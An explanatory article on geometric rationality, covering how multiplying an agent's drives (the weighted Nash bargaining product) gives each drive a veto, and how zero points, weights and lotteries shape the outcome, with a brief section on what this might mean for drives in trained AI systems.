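# Geometric rationality and the veto: combining an agent's drives by multiplying instead of adding

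## Adding or multiplying: two ways to combine conflicting drives

Geometric rationality is a family of decision-making methods in which an agent multiplies competing considerations instead of adding them. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2022) introduced the name in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight posts on the forum LessWrong. He argued that multiplying is often the fairer way for a group of people, or the parts of a single mind, to decide what to do.

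A person who wants to finish a novel and see friends has two drives that compete for the same evening. A drive, or subagent, is a part of an agent that can be described as having its own preferences. When drives conflict, the agent needs a rule for turning their separate preferences into one choice, and the familiar rule is to add. The agent scores each option by how well it serves each drive, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that drive counts, and chooses the option with the highest total. Under this *sum rule*, a gain for a strong drive can make up for any loss to a weak one, even if the chosen option doesn't serve the weak drive at all.

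The *product rule* raises each score to the power of the drive's weight and multiplies the results. An option that scores zero for any one drive therefore scores zero overall, however high its other scores are, which gives every drive a veto.

### What a utility measures

The scores in both rules are utilities, which decision theorists define using lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. A utility function only represents preferences the agent already has between lotteries. It gives every outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

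Suppose an agent likes a concert best and staying home least, and likes a walk exactly as much as a coin toss between the two. The numbers 0 for home, 1 for the walk and 2 for the concert represent those preferences, and so do 50, 60 and 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that if preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique "up to positive affine transformation". This means one can multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant and add any constant to all of them, and the numbers will still represent the same preferences. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and different degrees.

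This freedom is harmless for a single drive, but it matters when an agent combines two, because their preferences don't show how large one drive's unit is relative to the other's. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) covers the same problem for people instead of drives. When utilities are added, moving one person's zero adds the same constant to every option's total, so the ranking stays the same, but changing that person's scale can alter it. Garrabrant's example is the Cookie Monster, who gets "a bazillion" utility from each cookie, so maximizing the sum puts nearly all resources into cookies. When utilities are multiplied, a change of scale multiplies every option's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, but moving a zero can alter the choice.

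### The two expectations

Behind the two rules stand two ways of averaging. Take values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to one. The *arithmetic expectation* is the ordinary weighted average:

$$E = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The *geometric expectation* is the weighted geometric mean, which makes sense only if no value is negative:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n} = e^{\,w_1 \ln x_1 + \dots + w_n \ln x_n}$$

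The logarithmic form applies when all the values are above zero. With equal weights, the values 2 and 8 have an arithmetic expectation of 5 and a geometric expectation of 4. For 0 and 10, the arithmetic expectation is still 5, but the geometric expectation is 0. The geometric expectation never exceeds the arithmetic one, and the two are equal only when all the values with nonzero weight are the same. For a given arithmetic expectation, the geometric one is therefore generally higher when the values are closer together.

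The exponent on the right is the arithmetic expectation of the logarithms. Since $e^y$ increases with $y$, the option with the highest geometric expectation also has the highest expected logarithm. Economists and information theorists usually write the rule as "maximize expected log."

### Dividing a day

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose two drives with weights 0.9 and 0.1 have to divide a day. The first gets a share $t$, the second gets the rest, $1-t$, and each drive's utility equals its share.

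The sum rule scores a division at $0.9t + 0.1(1-t) = 0.1 + 0.8t$. This score is highest at $t = 1$, so the first drive gets the whole day. Even with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the result would be the same.

The product rule scores the same division at $t^{0.9}(1-t)^{0.1}$. To find the maximum, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{0.9}{t} - \frac{0.1}{1-t} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = 0.9$$

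The day splits 90/10, in proportion to the weights.

| Share of the first drive | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

The example favors the product rule a little, because a sum gives its most extreme results when utilities are linear. If each drive's utility were the square root of its share, so that the first hour was worth more than the last, the sum rule would give the second drive 1/82 of the day, or about 18 minutes, instead of none. The product rule would still divide the day 90/10.

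The example also shows that the sum rule depends on the scale of each drive's utilities, and the product rule on their zero point. Multiplying the second drive's utilities by ten changes none of its preferences, but the sum rule then gives it the entire day, while the product rule's answer stays the same. Adding 0.05 to all the second drive's utilities at their original scale leaves the sum rule's answer unchanged, but the product rule then gives the first drive 94.5% of the day. The product rule replaces an arbitrary choice of scale with an arbitrary choice of zero, and its appeal rests on the hope that a sensible zero is easier to find.

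Garrabrant gives a two-drive example in *Respecting your Local Preferences* (2022). Two thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The larger part first proposes that it should have all the time because it is larger. The agent ends up bargaining instead, and spends a third of its time on games.

### Chance inside, drives outside

A day divides neatly, but many choices do not, and then an agent may have to leave something to chance. An agent with several drives faces two kinds of averaging, one over the outcomes of a lottery and one over its drives. Garrabrant's working definition treats them differently. An agent is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution $P$ over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval, such that it ranks lottery $M$ at least as high as lottery $L$ exactly when

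$$G_{U \sim P}\; E_{O \sim L}\, U(O) \;\le\; G_{U \sim P}\; E_{O \sim M}\, U(O)$$

The formula first takes the ordinary average of each utility function $U$ over the outcomes $O$ of the lottery, then combines those averages across the utility functions with the geometric expectation. For a finite set of drives, $P$ is the list of weights, and the formula is the product rule applied to each drive's expected utility. He offered this definition for a single post and said he did not think it was good enough.

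The product rule takes each drive's expected utility before multiplying, and this order matters. Suppose two drives of equal weight must choose between two cities. One city gives the first drive a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, and the other city does the reverse. Each city scores zero under the product rule. A fair coin toss between them gives each drive an expected utility of one half, so the toss scores one half, and the agent strictly prefers it to either city. An agent that maximizes the expected value of a single utility function would never do this, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The product rule therefore conflicts with the standard axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down in the 1940s. Garrabrant accepted the conflict and rejected one of the axioms.

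This rule is easily confused with a simpler one, which keeps a single utility function and takes the geometric average over *outcomes*. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* considers that version. If a catastrophe has a utility of zero, any lottery with even the slightest chance of it also scores zero, so the agent avoids that risk whatever it must give up. The product rule for drives is milder about risk, because a drive can face a large chance of getting nothing, as in the coin toss, as long as its expected utility stays above zero.

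In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), another post in the sequence, Garrabrant calls the line between the two steps the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. Gains and losses cancel freely inside the boundary, so parts there may "exploit" each other, but units separated by it each have a claim to their share.

### Where the proposal comes from

The mathematics already existed in 2022, when Garrabrant grouped four techniques under the name "geometric rationality". The first is Nash bargaining, a rule for agreements between parties with different interests that maximizes the product of their gains. The mathematician John Nash derived it from a few axioms. The others are Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's wealth to bet; Thompson sampling, a method of learning by trial; and, "arguably", the Bayesian rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.

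Thompson sampling closely resembles combining drives by multiplying. An agent has several hypotheses about its surroundings, each favoring some action, and it picks each action with the probability that the action is best. If it puts 90% on a hypothesis that favors going left and 10% on one that favors going right, it goes left nine times in ten. The same maximization that divided the day among drives produces these proportions when hypotheses take the place of drives. An agent that added instead of multiplying would go left every time. Sampling also has a practical advantage, which *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* illustrates with a mistaken hypothesis that a harmless action will get the agent eaten by wolves. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough credence and always takes the action with the best expected result, it never tries the harmless action and never learns that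 there are no wolves. An agent that samples sometimes tries the action and finds out.

Garrabrant gave an argument for the Nash bargaining solution between people that does not use Nash's axioms. Suppose the zeros and the weights are settled, the parties may randomize, and some option gives all of them more than zero. Then their utilities can be rescaled so that a utilitarian, who maximizes the weighted sum, and an egalitarian, who maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off, can both choose the Nash bargaining solution. The divided day illustrates this. Rescale both drives so that each has a utility of 1 at the 90/10 split. The weighted sum is now 1 for every possible division, so the utilitarian is indifferent between them. The egalitarian chooses 90/10 because any other division pushes one drive below 1. The argument supports the product rule as a compromise, though it takes the zeros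 and the weights as given.

Garrabrant did not claim more for the sequence than it had. He described the post on bargaining as "mostly propaganda" for Nash's solution, and he closed the whole by conceding that he had no complete framework and no unified theory, and had left open where the zero points come from. A later post on LessWrong, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (December 2025), rebuilt the idea in a more mechanical way, starting from a single agent that maximizes expected utility and adding partners one at a time. Its version of the rule chooses the action, or the random mixture of actions, that maximizes

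$$\prod_i \left(E_i[U_i] - b_i\right)^{w_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the utility that party $i$ could secure by acting alone, and the subscript on $E_i$ allows each party its own beliefs about what an action will lead to. This makes the zero explicit, as the point at which cooperation is worth nothing to that party. The post lists a good many questions that remain unanswered, among them what the zero should be when some members of a large group could break away together.

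### Drives in a trained system

The rule an agent follows matters for AI alignment. Suppose training leaves an AI system with many drives, including a relatively weak concern for people. As the system grows more coherent, so that its choices fit together better, the strongest drive might take over, or the drives might settle into a compromise in which each keeps some influence. Researchers disagree about which to expect. If the system comes to add its drives, and they conflict as sharply as the two in the divided day, a concern for people with a weight of 0.1 ends up with no influence. If it comes to multiply them, that concern keeps a tenth of the day and can block any plan that would leave it with nothing.

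Richard Ngo, who credits Garrabrant's sequence as a significant influence, defends the hopeful possibility in *Coalitional agency*. He would like to show that coalitions of this kind are the most natural sort of agent, and that an agent with one narrow goal is a special case that arises when the coalition breaks down badly. He calls the idea speculative and still vague. Even if he is right, a veto guarantees only that a drive gets something. A concern for people with a weight of 0.001 would get about 86 seconds of the day.

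## How a zero becomes a veto, and what a drive gets above zero

A veto only rules options out. The remaining options determine how much a weak drive gets and how much the other drives lose as a result. Suppose an agent has a strong drive with a weight of 0.99 and a weak drive with a weight of 0.01, and must choose one of three options. Option A gives the strong drive its best possible utility and the weak drive zero, and option C does the reverse. Option B gives the strong drive half of its best possible utility and the weak drive a thousandth of its own.

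| Option | Strong drive | Weak drive | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.495 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The sum rule picks A. The product rule picks B, so the strong drive loses half its utility to give the weak drive a thousandth. That loss seems far out of proportion to the weak drive's 1% weight, though it shrinks to almost nothing if the agent can draw lots. The veto itself disappears if the zeros in the table are even slightly inexact.

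### Nash's bargaining problem

The product rule comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He started from each person's utility function and the set of all utility pairs the two could reach together. Both utilities are zero at the disagreement point, the outcome if they don't cooperate. They can agree to toss a weighted coin to choose between two agreements, so the set includes the straight line between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that the utilities have an upper limit and that at least one agreement would leave both people better off than no agreement.

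His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. Each has a veto without a rule granting it, because either can refuse and leave both with zero. A drive can't leave the agent it belongs to, so any veto it has must come from the way the agent combines its drives.

Nash then listed conditions that a fair solution should meet. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states them as four:

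1. Scale: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number multiplies that party's result by the same number and changes nothing else.
2. Irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they still choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
3. Symmetry: if the set looks the same after the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
4. Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for both.

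The only solution that meets all four is the agreement with the largest product $u_1 u_2$ among those that leave neither party below zero.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No reachable point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, lotteries would make the whole segment from (1, 1) to that point reachable, and the points on it near (1, 1) would have products above 1. The reachable set therefore lies on one side of the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$, and it fits inside a large square that has one side along that line and is symmetric between the parties. If the parties could choose from the whole square, they would choose (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the second condition they choose it there too.

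Nash illustrated the result with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is a higher sum but a product of only 56. Giving up the ball lowers Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, and the change in the product depends on these proportions.

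### How much depends on the axioms

Roth found that a condition very close to the veto can replace efficiency. He required only that both parties end up strictly above zero, kept the first three conditions, and got Nash's solution again. Suppose a rule meets these conditions but picks an agreement $z$ when a better one, $t$, is available. If we shrink each party's utilities until $t$ lands where $z$ was, the shrunken set contains $z$. It also lies inside the original set, once Roth has added all the points at which the parties get less, so the rule must still pick $z$. But by the scale condition it must pick the shrunken version of $z$, which is lower for at least one party. The contradiction requires $z$ to be above zero, since shrinking a zero leaves it where it was. Roth noted that the result holds for any number of parties. It also holds if the rule may leave everyone at zero, as long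 as it doesn't do so every time.

Multiplication is not the only way to give everyone a veto. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of four axioms for two people and derived a solution that gives both the same fraction of the most they could have gained, which also leaves neither at zero. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) instead relaxes the second condition, applying it only when all the parties have equal best possible utilities within the large set and within the small one. The resulting solutions still maximize a weighted product of utilities, each divided by that party's best, but the outcome can now respond to shifts in bargaining power.

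Garrabrant's own argument, in which a utilitarian and an egalitarian agree on Nash's solution, has a similar gap. Caspar Oesterheld asked in a comment whether other outcomes might also satisfy both. Garrabrant replied that many outcomes can when there are three or more people, if egalitarianism means only making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Nash's solution is the only one if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled utility.

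### Weights as extra copies

Nash's symmetry condition gives both parties the same weight. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterized the solutions that remain without it. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with first proposing these weighted solutions, in 1972. For any number of parties, the weighted solution is the product rule, with each party's utility measured from the disagreement point. The rule excludes agreements that leave any party below that point, because two losses could otherwise multiply to a positive score.

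*On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015) writes out the product for $n$ parties who divide a fixed sum. If their utilities are linear in money, maximizing the product gives each party its disagreement payoff plus a share of the remainder equal to its weight. The 90/10 division of the day is the case with two parties and disagreement payoffs of zero.

Kalai also showed that the weighted solutions are exactly the ones that arise from copying the parties and having all the copies bargain as equals. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore correspond to a committee of 100 equal members, in which 99 represent the strong drive and one represents the weak drive. The agreement strongly favors the 99, but it needs everyone's consent, so any member can block it, including the one who represents the weak drive.

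### Why any positive weight is enough

Under the product rule, a drive with any positive weight can veto an option, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. When the weak drive's utility is zero, its factor is $0^{0.01} = 0$, and the whole product is zero however large the other factor is. The same would happen with a weight of one billionth, but not with a weight of exactly zero, which would remove the drive from the product.

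The veto is useful only if some option leaves every drive above zero. If A and C were the only options and the agent could not draw lots, both would score zero. An option that gave both drives nothing would also score zero, so the rule could not rank the three. An agent with many drives could easily find that every option leaves at least one of them at zero. Nash excluded such cases by assuming that both parties could gain.

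Above zero, the weight matters a great deal. The logarithm of the score is

$$0.99 \ln u_s + 0.01 \ln u_w$$

where $u_s$ is the strong drive's utility and $u_w$ the weak drive's. Differentiating shows how much a small gain for each drive adds to it:

$$\frac{0.99}{u_s} \quad\text{for the strong drive}, \qquad \frac{0.01}{u_w} \quad\text{for the weak drive}$$

Each drive's marginal value is its weight divided by its current utility. At option B, this is 1.98 for the strong drive and 10 for the weak one, so the agent would give up to about five tiny units of the strong drive's utility for one of the weak drive's. If both drives had a utility of 0.5, it would instead give up to 99 tiny units of the weak drive's utility for one of the strong drive's. The marginal values are equal when the utilities are proportional to the weights, for example when the strong drive has 0.99 and the weak one 0.01.

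As $u_w$ approaches zero, the weak drive's marginal value grows without limit, which is why no gain to the strong drive can make up for a zero. But the marginal value is this high only when $u_w$ is very close to zero. Halving the weak drive's utility multiplies the score by $0.5^{0.01}$, a loss of about 0.7%, whether that utility is large or almost zero. Halving the strong drive's utility lowers the score as much as halving the weak drive's 99 times.

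Suppose the agent could change option A slightly, so that the strong drive still gets 1 and the weak drive gets a tiny amount $\delta$ instead of zero. The changed option beats B when

$$\delta^{0.01} > 0.5^{0.99} \times 0.001^{0.01} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta > 0.5^{99} \times 0.001 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-33}$$

The veto therefore blocks only options that score exactly zero for the weak drive. An option the strong drive favors can avoid the veto by scoring barely above zero for the weak one. Above zero, the weak drive counts only as much as its weight provides.

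### Drawing lots

If the agent may randomize, it can do much better than B by picking A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. The strong drive's expected utility is then $p$ and the weak drive's is $1 - p$, so the lottery scores $p^{0.99}(1-p)^{0.01}$. The best value of $p$ is 0.99, for a score of about 0.95, twice that of B. The strong drive loses 1% of its utility instead of half, and the weak drive's expected utility is ten times what it is under B.

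C makes this lottery especially good for the weak drive, but the strong drive would keep nearly as much without C. If the agent could mix only A and B, it would choose A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time, for a score of about 0.89. The strong drive would again have an expected utility of 0.99. The weak drive would have 0.00002, which is 2% of the most it could get from A and B alone.

These shares follow a general pattern. Suppose lotteries are available, and let $N_i$ be drive $i$'s expected utility at the product rule's choice. A small step from there toward any other reachable point $u$ cannot raise the score, which means that

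$$\sum_i \frac{w_i\,(u_i - N_i)}{N_i} \le 0 \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \sum_i \frac{w_i\, u_i}{N_i} \le 1$$

Now let $u$ be the point at which drive $i$ gets its best possible utility $b_i$ while no other drive falls below zero. No term in the second sum is negative, so drive $i$'s own term is at most 1, which gives $N_i \ge w_i b_i$. Each drive therefore gets at least a fraction $w_i$ of its best possible utility. A drive with a weight of 0.01 gets at least 1%, and it gets more when its goals partly overlap with those of the other drives or when it takes few resources to satisfy.

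Anbarci and Sun describe the same guarantee for two parties in terms of a random dictator, a party put in charge by a draw in which each party's chance of winning equals its weight. Neither party should do worse under the solution than it would expect to do from that draw. They proved that, for given weights, only the weighted Nash solution meets both this requirement and the condition about irrelevant alternatives. In the choice between A and C, the solution is the draw itself.

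The guarantee holds before the draw (ex ante). After the draw (ex post), in 99 cases out of 100, the agent does A and the weak drive gets nothing. Nash wrote that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains. If the same choice came up every day and the agent drew afresh each time, the weak drive would get its way about one day in a hundred, though it would still have a 37% chance of getting nothing in the first hundred days. An irreversible decision comes up only once, so a 1% chance of being in charge is weak protection for a drive that cares about something the agent could destroy permanently.

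### Protecting a drive after the draw

An agent could protect the weak drive ex post by taking logarithms of the outcomes as well. Instead of averaging each drive's utility over the lottery first, it would score each lottery at

$$\exp\Big(\sum_o p_o \sum_i w_i \ln u_i(o)\Big)$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of outcome $o$. This applies the geometric expectation twice, once over drives and once over chance.

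Any lottery with some chance of A, including the 99% lottery, now scores zero, because A gives the weak drive zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The agent therefore goes back to B, where the weak drive is certain to get its thousandth and the strong drive loses half its utility. In this example, the strong drive loses fifty times as much under ex post protection as under ex ante protection.

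The rule is also hard to use under ordinary uncertainty. If B carried a one-in-a-billion risk of leaving the weak drive with nothing, B would score zero too. Almost every real action carries a risk like this for some drive, so if an agent took the rule literally, all its options might tie at zero.

A milder rule multiplies the drives' scores within each outcome, then takes the ordinary average of those products, weighted by probability. A mixture of A and C still scores zero, because both outcomes score zero, while a one-in-a-billion risk of a zero hardly lowers B's score of 0.47. An agent using this rule still chooses B. It treats any outcome where a drive scores zero as the worst possible for the agent as a whole, but accepts a small chance of one if the other possible outcomes are good enough.

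### What a small floor does to the veto

All these vetoes depend on an exact zero. Suppose the agent adds 0.001 to every utility in the table, which lowers each drive's zero point by 0.001. Without lotteries, the options now score as follows:

| Option | Strong drive | Weak drive | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.001 |

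A wins easily. The weak drive still gets the least it can, but its factor in A's score is now $0.001^{0.01}$, or about 0.93, instead of zero. The floor has reduced the penalty from infinite to about 7%. If the strong drive can gain more than that, the agent will move the weak drive from its best outcome to its worst.

How small must a floor be for B to win? The calculation is nearly the same as the one for $\delta$, and the answer depends heavily on the weak drive's weight:

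| Weight of the weak drive | B beats A if the floor is below about |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 0.1 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 0.01 | $1.6 \times 10^{-33}$ |
| 0.001 | $2 \times 10^{-304}$ |

With two equal drives, the veto holds only for floors up to about a thousandth. For a drive with a weight of 0.01, the floor must be below about $10^{-33}$. The veto therefore breaks most easily for drives with little weight, which need it most because they have little other influence.

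Many systems cannot produce an exact zero. The logistic function, which programmers often use to turn a number into a score between 0 and 1, gets close to zero but never reaches it. Programs that take logarithms commonly add a small constant first, to avoid the logarithm of zero. With a constant of $10^{-8}$, the weak drive would need a weight of almost 0.06 to veto A. A computer can store much smaller values, since an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as about $10^{-38}$. But the agent would have to know that a drive's utility is zero to within one part in $10^{33}$, and no estimate from experience is that precise.

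Rounding causes the opposite problem. If a system treats every utility below 0.01 as zero, the weak drive's utility of 0.001 in option B becomes zero. B then scores zero, as A and C do, so the agent has vetoed its only compromise.

The product rule is much less sensitive to a floor when the agent can choose lotteries. A floor of 0.001 can remove the veto over single options, but when the agent can mix A and C, the same floor only lowers C's probability from 1% with exact zeros to about 0.9%. C's probability reaches zero only when the floor rises to about 0.0102, slightly more than the weak drive's weight.

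The rule that takes logarithms of outcomes averages the logarithms of the scores, so the agent never gains by mixing. This rule gave the weak drive the firmer guarantee when the zeros were exact, but with a floor of 0.001 the agent always chooses A and the weak drive has no chance.

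## Where the zero points, the weights and the list of parties come from

Adding 0.001 to a drive's utilities lowers its zero point by the same amount, which was enough to remove the weak drive's veto in the last example. Much larger shifts would also fit the drive's preferences, so the product rule needs the zero points as inputs, along with a weight for each drive and a list of the drives that count as separate parties.

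When the parties are people, Garrabrant lists three numbers that someone must supply for each of them: a weight, a zero point and a scale. The product rule needs only the weight and the zero point. He thought these two were the easiest to make progress on, which is part of his case for multiplying.

### Three places to put the zero

Suppose a woman has a drive to work and a drive to see friends, with equal weights. She can take a job abroad, accept a promotion, transfer to another office or keep her current job. Each drive's utility is zero at its worst possible outcome. If bargaining between the drives fails, she works every evening and weekend out of habit, which has a utility of 8 for the work drive and 0 for the friends drive.

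The table gives the product of the two drives' gains, measured from three different zero points, without lotteries. Taking the square root of each product, as the weights of one half require, would not change the order.

| Option | Utilities (work, friends) | Zero at the worst possible outcome | Zero at the current job | Zero at failed bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 10, 2 | 20 | vetoed | 4 |
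| Promotion | 9, 3 | 27 | vetoed | 3 |
| Transfer | 5, 5 | 25 | 1 | vetoed |
| Current job | 4, 4 | 16 | 0 | vetoed |

The preferences are the same in every column, but each column has a different winner. If each drive's zero is set at its worst possible outcome, the rule vetoes only options that give some drive that outcome. None of the four options does, so the promotion wins.

With the zero at the current job, each drive can block any change that leaves it worse off. The friends drive would lose one unit from the promotion and the work drive would gain five, but the rule still excludes it. This zero protects whatever each drive already has, regardless of how it got it. The protection is weaker if she can choose by lottery. The best lottery then gives the promotion a one-in-eight chance and the transfer a seven-in-eight chance. The rule allows this because the friends drive still gains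 on average.

If the zero point is what each drive gets when bargaining fails, the drive that does well without an agreement has the advantage. The work drive would get 8 from habit alone, so it blocks both the transfer and the current job. The friends drive would get nothing without an agreement, and the job abroad wins.

Bargaining theory normally uses the last of these zero points, because there is still an outcome when two people fail to agree. It is less clear what the outcome would be if two drives in one mind failed to agree, or whether that question has an answer.

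### Choosing a zero for moral theories

Moral philosophy has the same difficulty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, considered a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treated the theories as bargainers, weighted each by the person's credence in it, and applied the weighted Nash solution. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, they could not observe what happens when the bargaining fails, so they had to look for a disagreement point that would give sensible advice.

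One candidate is the "anti-utopia" point, which gives each theory the lowest utility it could get from the available options. This zero can move when a hopeless option appears. In one of their examples, a grant-maker named Abdullah divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
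|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence. Without the rat research, the zeros are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. If the rat research counts as an available option, the first theory's zero drops to −50. The disease project then has gains of 65 and 9, for a product of 585, but the cash transfers win with gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600. Including an application that Abdullah would never fund has changed where the money goes, and the theory that rates that application worst has lost influence.

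Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought he should choose as if the fourth application had never arrived. They therefore preferred to take the worst utilities only from options that are not dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one. This excludes the rat research, but the restriction does not help if a terrible option is some other theory's favorite.

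A second candidate for the zero points is the random dictator, a weighted draw between the parties' favorites. In the choice between jobs, this is a coin toss between the job abroad and the transfer, which gives the drives expected utilities of 7.5 and 3.5. Each of the four options is worse than this for at least one drive, so setting the zero points here vetoes all of them. Only a lottery can pass, and the best one picks the promotion 11 times in 16 and the transfer otherwise, for expected utilities of 7.75 and 3.625.

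They also considered taking the disagreement point from outside the bargaining problem, for instance doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from moral considerations. They found no choice uniquely compelling.

The choice matters most when one theory has very little weight. Let $a_1$ be the favorite of a theory with credence $p_1$, let $a_2$ be the favorite of a rival with credence $p_2$, and let $d$ be the disagreement point. If these are the only two options, apart from lotteries between them, the rule picks $a_2$ outright when

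$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-u_1(d)} \times \frac{u_2(a_2)-u_2(d)}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

Suppose the rival has a credence of only 1%. Each theory values its favorite at 1 and the other option at 0, and the disagreement point is worth −1000 to the first theory and −1 to the rival. The left side is about 0.0101 and the right side is 0.002, so the rival gets its favorite, $a_2$, with certainty. Relative to the disagreement point, choosing $a_2$ over the other option reduces the first theory's gain only from 1001 to 1000 but doubles the rival's from 1 to 2.

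Setting a party's zero point at a very bad outcome therefore weakens that party. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a drive from catastrophe by setting its zero at the worst possible outcome. The worse that outcome is, the farther above zero everything else lies, and the less the drive can influence choices between ordinary options.

### Threats and boundaries

If a party loses influence when its fallback gets worse, its rivals have a reason to make it worse. Suppose the friends drive could make the woman so miserable after a failed negotiation that the work drive would get 2 instead of 8. With the new zero points of 2 and 0, the job abroad scores 16, the promotion 21 and the transfer 15. The promotion now wins, so the friends drive gains from the threat without carrying it out.

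The pseudonymous writer Diffractor examined this incentive in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post about the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value. For two players, the rule maximizes their total payoff and divides it according to how they would do in an imaginary contest where each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. If one player acquires a harmful option that costs nothing to use, and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500 without using it. Players therefore have a reason to develop more harmful options.

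Diffractor suggested a kinder fallback, in which each party's strategy is its best response to the other's, so that each would want to carry out its strategy if talks collapsed. This would rule out harming the other party at one's own expense. However, there are usually many such pairs of strategies, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose one. With more than two parties, it was also unclear what a subgroup could expect if it broke away. Diffractor called the solution dissatisfying and the problem open.

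A commenter made the deeper objection that excluding threats because no one would want to carry them out assumes that the parties can't commit to them in advance. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who can commit in advance may do best by committing to drive straight on if bargaining fails, even though carrying out that threat would be disastrous.

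The trouble arises because one party can change another's fallback, which is what that party gets if they don't reach an agreement. People are partly protected from this. Someone who walks away from a negotiation can usually go home, and laws and customs discourage the other side from following, which keeps the fallback stable.

Garrabrant wanted the zero points to describe "a default world" that is achievable, so that everyone could have at least zero at once, and he suggested that "understanding boundaries" might help to identify it. A boundary in this sense is whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane or the walls of a house. Each party's zero would then be roughly what it could have if the others stayed on their own side of the boundary. He didn't develop the idea, and at the end of his sequence he was still asking where the zero points come from.

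The hint is harder to apply to drives. The woman's two drives share her body, her memory and her hours, and neither starts with an evening of its own. So it isn't obvious what the friends drive would have without interference from the work drive.

Another approach is to give each party a utility with a natural zero. In Thompson sampling, each hypothesis is in effect a party whose utility is the probability that the agent takes the best action under that hypothesis. This probability cannot be negative, and it is zero when the agent never takes that action. Garrabrant called this a "semi-principled" place for the zero. The drawback is that a party's utility no longer reflects how good its second choice is. If the woman's drives had utilities of this kind, she would toss a coin between the job abroad and the transfer and never consider the promotion, even though the lottery between the promotion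 and the transfer is better for both drives.

### Negative utilities and deadlock

An achievable zero point also means that some options will fall below it. The weighted Nash solution excludes those options because the product rule can't score them sensibly.

One reader of Garrabrant's sequence commented that most of the things he might want to maximize can be negative. Another replied that a bounded utility function can always be shifted upward until it is never negative. This is true, but the choice then depends on the size of the shift, so the problem of where to put the zero remains.

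Excluding options can also cause a deadlock, where no remaining option puts every drive above zero. Lotteries solve this when no utility is negative and each drive gets positive utility from at least one option, because a mixture of those options puts every drive above zero. They don't solve it when two drives want exactly opposite things and the zero is at the status quo, because whatever one drive gains from a change, or from a lottery over changes, the other loses. A contrarian drive's power depends far more on the zero than on its weight. With a weight of 0.001, it could block every change its opponent wanted if the zero were at the status quo, but it would get only a thousandth of its best possible utility if the zero were at its own worst outcome.

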